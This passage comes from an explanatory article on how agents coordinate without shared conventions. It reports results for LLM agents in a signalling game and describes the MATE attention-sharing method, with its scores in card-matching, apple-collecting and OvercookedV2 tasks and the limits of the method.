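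The same principles can make agents stop relying on arbitrary signals even when they could learn what those signals mean during the game. In a ten-round version of the animal game, Alice presses one of two buttons and Bob sees one of two signals, but neither initially knows which button causes which signal. The connection stays the same throughout, so Bob can learn what each signal means after a round or two. Agents that chose actions during play averaged 82 (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 77 (GPT-5.2) out of 100. With the principles, both fell to about 50 because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

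### Looking at the same card

Agents without shared habits can still use what happens during an episode if they can observe something about each other. In the five-card matching game of Benintendi and colleagues, players have seven steps to consider the cards before each privately picks one. Other-play alone does no better than chance in this game.

Their method, MATE, gives each agent a view of where its partner is directing its attention. The policy network produces a map of how much weight it gives to each part of the scene, and the partner receives this map at the next step. Since other-play relabels the scene differently for each agent in training, the program has to translate the map:

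$$\tilde{A}^j_{t-1} = \phi^i\big((\phi^j)^{-1}(A^j_{t-1})\big)$$

It undoes the partner's relabeling $\phi^j$ and applies the agent's own relabeling $\phi^i$, so that both maps refer to the same physical card. An extra training loss encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner will soon attend to.

Agents trained with MATE matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with strangers. Removing any part of the method, whether other-play, the extra loss or the ability to see the partner's attention, left agents no better than chance with strangers. Agents trained without other-play still matched perfectly with their own partners, so they had gone back to private conventions.

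Seeing the partner's attention gives these agents information that ordinary other-play agents lack, so the comparison with other-play alone doesn't show which training method is better. But it does show that strangers can break a tie within an episode when the rules provide no way to do it. The agents still match less often than they could. If players could see which card their partner was pointing to and used the coin-tossing rule from Permuted Levers, they would match more than 99% of the time by the final choice.

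MATE's advantage was smaller where agents saw less of each other's surroundings. In a grid game where two agents must collect apples together, MATE scored 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.229 for ordinary training. In an OvercookedV2 kitchen, where the two cooks' views overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, it scored 132.2, compared with 116.8 for other-play. That difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the other-play score.

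MATE still depends on a list of symmetries that people supply, and its training requires a program that can identify the relevant objects. Designers must also agree in advance that their agents will share attention maps, because a MATE agent has nothing to follow if its partner doesn't send one.
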